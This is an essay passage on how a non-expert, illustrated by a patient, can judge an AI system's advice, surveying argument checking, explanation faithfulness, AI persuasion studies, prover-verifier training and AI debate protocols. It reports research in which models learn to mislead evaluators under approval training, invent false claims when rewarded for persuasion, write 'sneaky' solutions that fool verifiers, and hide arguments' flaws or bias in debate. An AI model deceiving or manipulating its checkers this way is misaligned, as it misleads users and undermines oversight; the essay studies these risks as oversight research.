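For this argument to give the patient direct justification, in Goldman's sense, she needs grounds for accepting its premises and for thinking they support its conclusion. Goldman expects novices to struggle with both. The first and fourth claims are esoteric for the patient. An expert will call the support strong, but a rival will often deny it, and the novice is badly placed to tell who is right.

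Sometimes the patient can judge whether the claims support the conclusion without knowing the subject. She might notice that, even if the first four claims are true, a lower dose of the old drug could also bring its level down. The argument leaves out this possibility, so it doesn't yet show that she should switch. If she points this out, the system may reply that a lower dose would no longer control the disorder, which fills the gap with another claim she can't check.

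Asking for reasons therefore helps her reject a bad argument more than it helps her accept a good one. A normal level of the old drug would refute this argument, although there could be another good reason to switch. Even if the level were high, the new drug might be no better for her.

### Following an argument and finding one

Zhang and colleagues think that reviewing a model's argument suits the way people reason. They cite the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who argued in 2011 that people tend to be better at evaluating arguments put to them than at scrutinising their own. If so, the patient will probably look harder for flaws in the system's argument than in her own, but that helps only if she can recognise them.

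Whether the patient can judge the argument depends on why she could not have produced it. A club chess player may fail to find a forced checkmate in five moves but can follow one that a program shows him, because he knows the rules and can try every reply. He lacked only the time or skill to search for it. The patient could not have produced her argument because she doesn't know how the body removes either drug. The system has given her an explanation of that, but she is no more able to judge it than before.

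### Checking one step at a time

A novice can break the review into smaller questions. The following procedure extends the kinds of challenge that Zhang and colleagues suggest:

1. Ask for the conclusion in one sentence, and don't let it change during the review.
2. Ask for the premises as a short list.
3. Mark the premises you can check, and check them against something other than the source.
4. Ask for each step separately, with the premises it uses. Then ask whether the step would follow if those premises were true.
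5. Look for a case in which all the premises are true and the conclusion is false, such as the lower dose.
6. Ask what finding would refute the conclusion, and look for that finding.

If a premise fails a check and the source replaces it, the novice should check the new argument from the beginning. Otherwise the source can keep replacing premises until it offers one she can't check.

Small questions are useful because people make more mistakes on big ones. Zhang and colleagues model a person's reliability as depending on the difficulty of the check, her effort and her expertise. They prove that in some cases a person can't reliably check an argument by reading it all once, but several small checks with the same total effort keep the risks of accepting a false claim and rejecting a true one within set limits. In their example, five quick random checks of a matrix product meet the limits, but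 redoing the multiplication with the same effort doesn't. They assumed the difficulty of each task instead of measuring it, so the example shows that splitting a check can help, but not that it usually does.

Splitting an argument into steps also gives the checker more chances to make a mistake. If she judges each step correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, her chance of judging all 50 steps of an argument correctly is only 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. To raise that chance to 90%, she would have to judge each step correctly about 99.8% of the time.

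A reader who judges each step correctly 95% of the time will wrongly object to two or three steps, on average, in a sound 50-step argument. If one step is bad, she will object to three or four, most of them sound steps. Having an objection is therefore weak evidence that the argument is unsound. She is 19 times as likely to have no objections if the argument is sound than if it has one bad step, but she will rarely have none in either case.

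She can do much better by rechecking the steps she objected to and keeping only the objections she makes twice. If her mistakes on the two occasions are independent, she will pass a sound argument 88% of the time and still catch a single bad step 90% of the time. The second look adds only two or three checks on average when the argument is sound. The improvement depends on her mistakes being careless. If she objected because she misunderstands a technical term, she will object again.

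In 2020, researchers tested step-by-step judging in what they called factored evaluation experiments. Each judge saw only one step of an argument, and the researchers combined the verdicts. Zhang and colleagues report that the judges could flag some invalid arguments, but that their judgments of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

Models have since taken over much of this work. Some score each step of a solution, and others split a text into single facts and compare each with a reference source. When people do the judging, a model can write a critique to help them. A 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues found that such critiques help people notice flaws they would otherwise miss. Unlike a proof checker such as Lean, a model that checks steps can have blind spots that don't show in its average score. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that models acting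 as judges favour longer answers and answers they wrote themselves.

### Plausible, faithful and checkable explanations

When the patient asks why, she may get an explanation that is good in one way and bad in another. An explanation is plausible if it sounds right to her. It is faithful if it describes how the system actually reached its answer. It is checkable if it gives her a way to find out whether the answer is right.

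Suppose the system recommends the new drug because most of the texts it learned from recommend it. If it then explains that the new drug is gentler on people with her mutation, the explanation may be plausible without being faithful. If it says that it is following the majority, the explanation is faithful, but she still can't tell whether the majority is right about patients like her. If it cites the page of a trial report that gives results for patients with her mutation, she can check the recommendation, even if the system found the page only after choosing the drug.

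A user can rarely tell whether an explanation is faithful. Zhang and colleagues cite research showing that a model's written reasoning can leave out factors that influenced its answer. They follow Fok and Weld (2024), who argue that help from AI improves people's decisions only when it makes the AI's recommendation easier to verify. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) similarly distinguishes explainability, which concerns how a model reasoned, whether or not it reasoned well, from legibility, which lets someone verify a solution without knowing how the model found it.

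The patient mainly needs to know whether the drug will work, so a checkable explanation is more useful to her than a faithful one. A developer who wanted to know whether a system was deceiving people would still need faithful explanations.

### When the explanation is wrong

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) measured how often people believe plausible explanations of wrong answers. In the study, 80 crowdworkers judged whether claims were true. Other crowdworkers had written the claims to be hard to judge, and half were false. Some participants saw only the claim, some also saw ten passages from Wikipedia, and some saw ChatGPT's verdict with a short explanation. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, judged the claims from the same passages and was right 78% of the time.

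| What participants saw | Accuracy on all claims | When ChatGPT was right | When ChatGPT was wrong | Time per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% | – |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.5 minutes |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1 minute |

ChatGPT's explanations saved time and were as useful on average as the passages, but participants who read a wrong explanation did worse than people with no help. Participants accepted ChatGPT's verdict 87% of the time when it was right and 65% of the time when it was wrong, so their acceptance raised the chance that the verdict was right only from 78% to about 83%. They would have scored slightly higher by accepting every verdict without reading the explanation.

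In another version, participants saw ChatGPT's arguments both for and against a claim. They relied less on wrong explanations but were no more accurate than people who read the passages. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. ChatGPT's argument against it was that more than one spacecraft had visited, because people had proposed future missions, and that Neptune's 14 known moons contradicted the claim. A reader can see that neither point follows without knowing any astronomy. A novice would have had much more trouble spotting an invented mission.

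Newer models make fewer mistakes than GPT-3.5, so readers will meet wrong explanations less often. The experiment doesn't show whether those explanations will be easier or harder to recognise as wrong.

### Training a model on approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on people's approval teaches a model to get wrong answers approved. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, using automatic rewards meant to imitate human judgment. Paid evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer about a story and ten to judge each program. Training raised the approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly improved accuracy. The share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65% in one of the two story experiments, and by 18 points for programs.

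A later re-analysis casts serious doubt on the story results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the program that assigned rewards was given the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, but not the story. The model was given such a short extract that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from it. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to argue convincingly.

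Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the story experiments with a newer model, the full stories and room for the model to reason before answering, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but went back to the incomplete stories, accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that access to the full story made most of the difference. They did not repeat the human evaluation or the programming experiment. The programming experiment had a milder version of the problem, with about 30% of the task descriptions cut short. They still consider the risk real, and say that training on users' feedback has caused misleading behaviour in products.

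We can therefore learn little about ordinary training from the original experiment. It resembles the novice's situation in one way, because a judge who hasn't read the story can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. But the trained model usually couldn't either, whereas the source a novice consults knows more than she does.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes a newer experiment in which researchers trained two small models only on how far they shifted a simulated listener's beliefs. On one set of cases, a model invented about one claim per conversation before training and more than six after 100 training steps. The trained models used false information in 73% of conversations with a neutral listener and in nearly all conversations with a stubborn one. A novice who keeps demanding reasons without checking them could likewise lead a source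 whose training rewarded persuasion to use false information more often. But commercial developers don't train on belief change alone, and real listeners may react differently from simulated ones.

### How well AI persuades people

Frontier models are already very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants, in which AI systems competed against people who persuade professionally or competitively. Most of the researchers work at Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In the first experiment, participants rated a policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved ratings 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did. The AI systems moved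 ratings 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

The AI systems' persuasive advantage over the debaters seems to come from giving more information. The AI systems wrote 294 words per message on average and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to the debaters' speed and length, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of about 37, and was no more persuasive than debaters who had since practised against AI.

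Across groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with how strongly participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was linked as strongly to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones.

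These participants were discussing policy and had not been asked to check facts. People with money or health at stake may be more careful. The average shift produced by AI had also fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later. Still, the results are a reason to distrust the feeling that a long, detailed answer has settled a question. At ten minutes a claim, a novice would need about six hours to check 37 claims. She would do better to ask for the three claims on which the recommendation most depends and the strongest evidence against it, and check those.

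People can also be persuaded of things that are plainly false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. It changed people's beliefs substantially in both directions, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants rated the model that promoted the conspiracy as more informative and collaborative, and afterwards reported more trust in AI.

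Arguments against the conspiracies did better in other ways. They produced more of the very large changes in belief, and later corrections reversed the effect of the arguments in favour. But if a model can shift someone's belief about as far towards a falsehood as towards a truth, the shift is almost no evidence of whether the claim is true, and she would have to rely on whatever she had checked.

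### Training models to write checkable solutions

Developers can train a model to write solutions that a weaker checker can verify. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI first trained a model only to get school mathematics problems right. Its accuracy improved, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution made more mistakes and worked more slowly than they had with the model's solutions from before this training.

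The researchers then trained three roles against one another, over several rounds:

- A small model, the verifier, learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
- A larger model in a "helpful" role earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier.
- The same larger model in a "sneaky" role earned rewards for incorrect solutions that convinced the verifier.

The sneaky solutions gave the verifier practice at catching subtle mistakes, and it became harder to fool. By the end, people judged the helpful model's solutions as accurately as they had judged the untrained model's, and the helpful model solved many more problems than the untrained one. It still solved only about 60%, compared with about 80% for the model trained only to be correct. The researchers call this loss a legibility tax.

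The known answers were essential, because a model rewarded only for convincing the verifier, whether or not it was right, could learn to be wrong more than 80% of the time. A verifier with a thousandth of the larger model's computing power could still be fooled this way until the fourth round. Training became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the larger model's computing power, though the researchers couldn't rule out poorly chosen settings as the cause. A system far ahead of every person might therefore be hard to train this way with people as the verifiers.

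The human tests also used school mathematics, which most adults could work out for themselves given more than 45 seconds. They show that training against a small model can help people in a hurry, but not that it would help novices.

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) tried to avoid the legibility tax by splitting the work between two models. One solves the problem, and the other, the translator, rewrites the solution in a checkable form while keeping the same answer. In their test, the solver got 57.0% of problems right and the translated solutions 56.9%, while a single model trained to do both jobs got 22.3%. They suggest that the single model may have done badly partly because it had no room to reason before writing its solution. The translator also lost reward for being convincing when the solver was wrong, so it learned not to defend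 wrong answers. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translated solutions easier to check.

Current reasoning models write out long reasoning before they answer, and developers have mostly trained that reasoning to produce correct answers. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested whether weaker models can use it. They collected 84,396 samples of reasoning from 12 open models, gave the opening part of each to two much smaller models, and measured how often the smaller models could finish the problem. More accurate models tended to produce less useful reasoning, but the correlation was weak (−0.39). The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh of the 12 for usefulness, while Kimi K2 Thinking, also among the most accurate, ranked first.

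The measure also helped predict whether a weak model could verify the working, but mainly in mathematics and logic. It helped less when the working depended on facts, as the patient's argument mostly does. Even perfectly clear working would not give her the facts about her mutation.

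## Cross-examination and debate

A written argument contains only what the system put into it, and the patient can learn more by asking about what it leaves out. In an arrangement researchers call consultancy, one AI system argues for an answer, and a weaker judge questions it before deciding whether to believe it. Julian Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy in 2023 as a baseline for debate, in which a second system argues for a different answer.

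### Questioning one source

The patient can cross-examine the system as follows:

1. Ask for the recommendation and the evidence for it, and save the reply.
2. Ask for the meaning of any vague word. If the system says that most patients improved, ask how many did and what counted as improvement.
3. Write down the remaining questions before asking any of them.
4. Ask for details that a false account would have to invent, such as how many patients each trial enrolled, how many dropped out and why.
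5. Look up the details that appear in published reports.
6. Return to some details later, from another direction, in a conversation where the system can't see its earlier replies. If it said that 12 of 80 patients dropped out, ask what percentage finished.

The second step stops the source from choosing a meaning later. In early debate experiments with people, a dishonest debater could use an ambiguous term and settle on a definition only after hearing the objection. The third step limits how far the source can steer the conversation. According to Zhang and colleagues, many of the judges' mistakes when questioning human consultants arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

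Questions that return to an earlier point are difficult for a human liar, who has to remember what he made up. An AI system can reread the whole conversation, so asking them in the same conversation tests little except its arithmetic.

Systems sometimes misreport real trials, so a wrong detail doesn't prove that the system invented the account. Suppose each detail has a one-in-three chance of being wrong if the account is invented and a one-in-twenty chance if it is genuine, independently of the others. A patient who checks five details will find at least one error in 87% of invented accounts, but also in 23% of genuine ones. She will find two or more errors in 54% of invented accounts and only about 2% of genuine ones. She is about six times as likely to find no errors if the account is genuine.

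Cross-examination is good at exposing made-up claims. It is much worse at exposing a system that describes two trials correctly but overlooks a third that contradicts them. The patient can ask whether the system has left anything out, but she doesn't know enough to ask about the third trial by name, as a well-informed rival might.

### Dialectical superiority

Goldman considers a novice who watches two experts argue. Whenever the second expert offers evidence, the first offers an apparent rebuttal, but the second never manages to rebut the first's evidence. The novice can't tell whether the rebuttals are true or how strongly the unanswered evidence supports the first expert's conclusion. Goldman calls the first expert's advantage dialectical superiority, and thinks the novice may reasonably treat it as a sign of greater expertise, though not a conclusive one.

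In Goldman's indirect justification, a novice infers an expert's superior expertise from their performance in debate, then infers from that expertise that their claim is true. Either inference can fail, since the better debater may not be the better expert, and the better expert may be wrong on the question.

Goldman says he doesn't mean mere debating skill, but a novice may struggle to tell the two apart. A quick, smooth reply might show that an expert has already thought about the rival's points. Goldman considers this a much weaker sign, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can look better informed than they are. He also cites Scott Brewer's warning that demeanour is an especially poor guide where people pay well for it, as they did in the sophists' time and still do in adversarial courts. Speed is practically worthless as a sign when the source is an AI system, because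 it can reply quickly and fluently whether or not its claims are accurate.

Goldman's main sign of a poorly informed expert, the unanswered point, also loses much of its value because an AI system can produce an apparent rebuttal to almost anything. If a well-informed expert leaves one point in ten unanswered and a poorly informed one leaves four in ten, the poorly informed expert is four times as likely to leave a given point unanswered. But if both sides always reply, the novice has to judge whether each reply really answers the point, and Levy doubts she can do that without some expertise of her own.

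When both debaters are copies of one model, neither knows more than the other, so doing better in the debate isn't a sign of knowing more. Unless the difference is luck, the copy that does better probably had the easier position to defend. That position may have been easier to defend because it is true, and the case for AI debate depends on how often that is the reason.

### How AI debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate mainly as a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge directly. The simplest version has five parts:

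1. Two AI systems receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
5. One system's win is the other's loss, so each tries to expose the other's mistakes.

The debate proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues say that whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical question.

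"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which Alice and Bob advise a judge on where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Without comparing the beaches or the weather, or considering Hawaii, the judge has followed one line of argument to a claim she can check.

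A complete case for either destination would be a huge tree containing every point and every chain of replies to it. The debate follows a single path through the tree. If both debaters are strong, that path is still evidence about the rest, because Alice would have used a better objection to Bali if she had one. Similarly, a beginner can't tell whether a professional's opening move in Go is good, but can count the score after two professionals have played the game out. A debater may not drop a losing argument and start a new one. If Alice had answered Bali by suggesting Hawaii, she would have lost, because she would have conceded that Alaska was not the best answer.

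A dispute over a count of prime numbers shows how little the judge may have to do. There are 172 primes from 1 to 1,024. Suppose Alice says that there are 173. Bob asks her to split the total, and she says that 97 are in the lower half of the range and 76 in the upper half. The true figures are 97 and 75, so Bob points to the upper half. They repeat this with each false figure until, after ten splits, Alice is defending a claim about one number, for example that 961 is prime. The judge divides 961 by 31 with no remainder and rules against Alice. The judge has only had to check that Alice's figures add up and test one number. A count up to a billion would need only about 30 splits. If Alice had given the true total, Bob would have had no winning reply.

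Irving and colleagues proved a general version of this result. They showed that for any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, there is a fast judge for whom a debate of reasonable length gives the right answer if both sides play perfectly. Interactive proofs can handle the same class of problems. Unlike an interactive proof with a single source, though, debate doesn't need the checker's judgments to follow written rules, which is an advantage when the judge is a person.

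The result assumes that the debaters play perfectly, which may take far more computing power than any real system has. In the prime-counting example, Bob has to know how many primes each half contains. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the honest side might have to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. They designed protocols in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number, even against a dishonest side with exponentially more computing power. However, the debaters must then write out the full argument in a form that people can judge.

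The result also does not cover a judge who makes mistakes. Zhang and colleagues note that formal analyses of debate treat the human's judgments as correct by definition, so the guarantee does not apply to a patient who misreads the final piece of evidence.

The debaters must also be able to show the judge evidence that can't be faked. Irving and colleagues say there is no useful way to debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody ever reveals it. Two systems could narrow a dispute about the patient's old drug to its concentration in her blood, which a laboratory can measure. But they might instead narrow it to what would have happened to her on that drug in five years' time, which nobody could check, and she would be no closer to an answer.

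In their first experiment, Irving and colleagues had two systems debate which handwritten digit an image showed by revealing a few of its pixels to a simple classifier. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The systems could reveal only real pixels from the image, so neither could invent evidence.

### When neither side can find the flaw

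Suppose Alice presents a false conclusion with a 100-step argument in which one step is wrong, and neither she nor her opponent, Bob, knows which. Bob may know that the conclusion is false, but if he has to name the bad step, he will guess right one time in a hundred. The judge can't just believe him that there is a mistake somewhere, because he could say the same about a sound argument.

Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people as both debaters and judges. They fixed several other weaknesses in the rules, but *Debate update* reports that a dishonest debater can often make an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem. They had no fix for it and thought it might seriously limit what debate can do.

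*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the two sides different jobs. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims, and Bob, the estimator, states how probable each one is. Alice then picks a claim and says whether Bob's figure is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. Bob no longer has to find the flaw in Alice's argument, and he wins if she can't find a flaw in his probabilities.

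In the 100-step argument, Bob can say that each step is 99% likely to be right. Alice doesn't know which step is wrong either, so 99% is also her best estimate for any step she picks. She can't show that Bob has made a mistake, so she loses.

An honest Alice can lose in the same way. Suppose all 100 steps are right, and Bob again gives each a 99% chance of being right. His figures are too low by only one percentage point each, too little to separate her argument from the flawed one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee a win for an honest prover only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't greatly affect the truth of the main one. She must also be able to settle the smaller claims herself.

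An honest Bob can win even without stability, using about as much computation as Alice. Without stability, the protocol therefore rejects good arguments but doesn't accept bad ones. That suits a developer who can ask for another argument, but it's worse for the patient, who stays on the old drug when a sound case for the new one is rejected.

Bob's guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, and his winning strategy can depend on how Alice plays. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint. The error came from the preprint's definition of stability.

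### Arguments that can survive mistakes

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of stable problems, with a guarantee for each individual question. Alice breaks her claim into smaller claims and says which are true. Bob either shows that her conclusion depends too delicately on them or picks one at random, with probabilities calculated from the argument's structure, and the debate continues on that claim.

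Suppose everyone agrees to accept a claim if most of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. There are 99 papers, and Alice says that 66 of them qualify. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers qualify, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob doesn't need to know in advance which ones those are. If he picks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one-in-four chance of finding a bad one, and 11 independent picks give him more than a 95% chance of finding at least one.

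If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 qualify, a single bad paper could overturn the result, so Bob might have to check all 50. Under the new rules he can object that the argument is too delicate, and Alice loses.

Debates with several levels take more work. If Alice has to break up the claim about each paper, and then break up the resulting claims the same way, Bob's chance of catching her in one debate falls to about 1 in 64, so he needs about 190 debates for a 95% chance. Checking everything would mean settling 99³ claims, or almost a million. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better if it relies only on people's judgments, with no information about how they reach them.

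An argument that needs every step to be right becomes more fragile as it gets longer. The patient's argument for switching has four premises. If one is false, checking one at random would find it a quarter of the time, about as often as in the example with 66 papers. With 100 steps, the check would be 25 times less likely to find the error. She should therefore prefer a short argument, or several separate lines of evidence that support the conclusion as long as most of them hold, to a long chain. Each of these protocols still needs someone who can settle the claim at the end.

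### Experiments with human judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of earlier experiments as mixed. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates didn't help people answer hard questions about a long text. In 2023, Michael and colleagues let debaters read a text that the judges couldn't see, and the judges did better with debate than with consultancy. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues used a similar set-up with language models. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and the judges became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive.

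In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues also tested debate on questions without a hidden text. On these, debate didn't consistently beat a judge answering alone. It could reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. The hidden text may therefore explain much of the earlier success, because it gave the debaters information that the judge couldn't have known.

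Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life and the history of supersonic aircraft, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each, with one true and one false statement per pair. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one statement in a pair, in three turns of up to 100 words, with no hidden text to draw on. Both wrote at the same time, because earlier work had found that judges can favour whoever speaks second. The researchers recruited 507 people across five experiments, about half of whom started with a false general belief about the topic. Each person chose a statement, read one exchange and chose again.

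| What participants did | Right before | Right after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Read a debate, then answered a question on a related subtopic | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Questioned one consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Read a debate, then voted in groups, with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |

The p-values are corrected for multiple tests. The first is good evidence that reading a debate corrected more judges than it misled. The second comes from comparing final accuracy with guessing, and its value of 1.0 means that the researchers found no reliable difference. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carries over to related subtopics, because accuracy there ended up almost the same as in the first row. But their estimate of the difference between the two accuracies ranges from 15 points in one direction to 13 in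 the other, so we can't tell from these data whether it does.

The first result is also smaller than it looks. The percentages fit 38 right answers from 92 people at first and 53 afterward. The judges could have been guessing by the end, since the margin of error is about ten points. Their false beliefs had put them well below 50% at the start. The consultancy group began ten points higher and so had less to correct. It finished about nine points behind the debate group, but with groups this small, that gap could easily be due to chance. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves and had no specialists check them.

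Carro and colleagues found that highly confident readers of debates were right more often than readers overall. Among all readers, whether they read alone or in groups, 61.3% were right after the debate, compared with 75% of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. Only 27.6% of readers were that confident.

A patient who judges debates about as well as these participants should change her mind very little. Suppose her first system is right 80% of the time, and a rival persuades her that it is wrong. If her verdicts are right 57.6% of the time, her confidence in the first answer should fall from 80% to about 75%. Even if she feels very sure and belongs to the group that was right 75% of the time, it should fall only to 57%, so she would still do better to follow the first system than her own impression of who won.

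### Experiments with AI judges

Carro and colleagues also showed the debates to weaker language models. They asked each model to judge with no instructions about what to believe, and again after telling it to hold either a true or a false general belief about the topic. The table shows the five commercial models' accuracy before and after reading the debates.

| Judge | No instructed belief | Instructed belief |
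|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 52.3% → 50.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 53.8% → 60.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1% |

Only three of these changes were statistically significant, and all were improvements: GPT-5.2 without an instructed belief, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro with one. Three small open models got worse when they had no instructed belief, and one, Gemma 3 4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The paper's title is therefore too sweeping, but a user can't count on a weaker model to judge a debate well.

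Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information that the judge lacks. The models had probably seen most of these facts in training, so their scores started high and had little room to improve. A belief that a model is instructed to hold is also an imperfect imitation of a real one, because the model may stick to it only to follow instructions.

With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, consultancy lowered accuracy from 92% to 75% when the judge had been instructed to hold a true belief, and raised it from 11% to 21% when the belief was false. This is what one would expect if the judge tends to move towards the consultant's position, since consultants argued for each side equally often. Debate instead made the judge more likely to keep its initial belief. Accuracy rose from 91% to 93% when that belief was true and fell from 13% to 8% when it was false.

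In the earlier experiments, too, judges did worse under consultancy than under debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. The patient's own system is presumably wrong much less often. When researchers assign the sides, judges also can't use the answer the system would have given unprompted as evidence.

Using several copies of one model as a jury didn't help. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges who alone held the right answer gave it up during discussion 26% of the time, while judges who alone held the wrong answer switched to the right one only 18% of the time. Discussion did help panels of seven judges with different personas, drawn at random from five models, raising their accuracy from 58% to 64%.

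### Running a debate

The patient can still use a debate to find out what to check:

1. Ask two systems, in separate conversations, to write opening cases for different treatments, so that neither sees the other's case first.
2. Give each system the other's strongest point and ask it to answer that point alone.
3. Keep going until they disagree about something that she or her doctor can check, and check it.
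4. Swap the sides and repeat. If the same system seems to win both times, it is probably just the better advocate.

The third step produces the most useful evidence because it gives her a fact, such as that the trials excluded patients with her mutation, rather than an impression of who argued better.

### What truthful debaters choose to show

A debate can reach the right verdict and still mislead the judge about something else. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) imagine a debate over whether a bridge is unsafe. One debater also wants to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage. Many true points would show that the bridge is unsafe, and the debater can pick those that also hint at poor maintenance. The judge correctly concludes that the bridge is unsafe, but also forms an opinion about the cause that nobody has argued for or tested.

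A debater wins only by changing the verdict, so it has little reason to object to bias that leaves the verdict unchanged. For example, a system could make an honest case for giving a patient a new drug while choosing the trials that favour one manufacturer's version. Its opponent, arguing for the old drug, would gain nothing by pointing this out.

Holland and colleagues studied a formal model of debate in which one side reports a probability at each step and the other can challenge it. They proved that a debater can shift its reports by amounts too small to challenge, with almost no effect on its chance of winning. Over many rounds, these shifts can add up to a clear signal about a hidden matter. They haven't tested this with real systems. The signal can also be true in their model, so their result measures how much a debater can convey beyond the question, whether or not it deceives anyone.

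They propose letting the other side also challenge a persistent lean across many rounds. A window of 100 rounds can expose a lean about ten times smaller than a single round can, but the judge has to do more checking. A patient can't run such a test, but she can write down the question before the debate starts and afterwards list anything else she has come to believe. If she now thinks one manufacturer's version is better, she should treat that as a new claim and check it separately.

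## How much the checker needs to know

Levy doubts that a patient who has asked for second opinions and staged a debate can judge what the results are worth. He accepts that the kinds of evidence on Goldman's list separate reliable experts from unreliable ones, and that people already use it. But he thinks this evidence only lets the patient extend the trust she already has. Someone who trusts a university will trust its professors, and someone who trusts an institute that denies climate change will trust the scientists it gives prizes to. Neither can use the professorship or the prize to find out which institution deserves trust.

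### Why judging experts may take expertise

Goldman hoped for evidence that would show that one novice is trusting well and another badly. Levy's case against him runs as follows:

1. A novice can't settle a disputed question in a field, because she lacks the training and the evidence.
2. She therefore has to judge the people who disagree, by signs such as their arguments, their supporters and their past success.
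3. In a lasting dispute both sides can display these signs, and only someone with expertise in the field can tell which display to believe.
4. People who judge such matters without the expertise are unreliable, so a novice who knows that she has done so should not rely on the result.

Most of the paper defends the claim about lasting disputes. A well-prepared speaker for an oil company can answer a climate scientist smoothly, and Levy expects such speakers to outshine real experts unless the experts are skilled debaters too. A checker who judges people by their replies can therefore rule out only those who barely know the subject or argue badly.

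Levy thinks that agreement among experts is real evidence and easy to find out about. This evidence is harder to judge when dissenters admit that most experts disagree with them but blame groupthink. Agreement counts for less when the experts are not independent, but scientists can't work without depending on one another. A biologist accepts evolutionary theory partly on trust, and drops a line of research because her colleagues have dropped it. An outsider could tell this from herding only by knowing how far people in that field ought to defer, and to whom. The right amount of deference probably differs between computational linguists and glaciologists, and even between branches of one subject. Citation counts raise the same problem. Dissenters may have few citations because their evidence is weak or because journals shut them out.

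A source's interests are no easier to judge. Climate scientists depend on grants, as their opponents point out, and the tobacco industry paid for genuine research into rare causes of lung cancer other than smoking. Levy thinks the two kinds of funding distort research to different degrees, but that it takes expertise to see why.

Levy compares the novice with an epistemic trespasser, Nathan Ballantyne's term for an expert who passes judgment in someone else's field. A scientist who knows how viruses evolve is usually not competent to decide whether a lockdown does more good than harm. Levy argues that if we should distrust experts who do this, we should distrust novices even more when they decide which side of a scientific dispute has the better arguments or the more independent supporters.

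### The optimists

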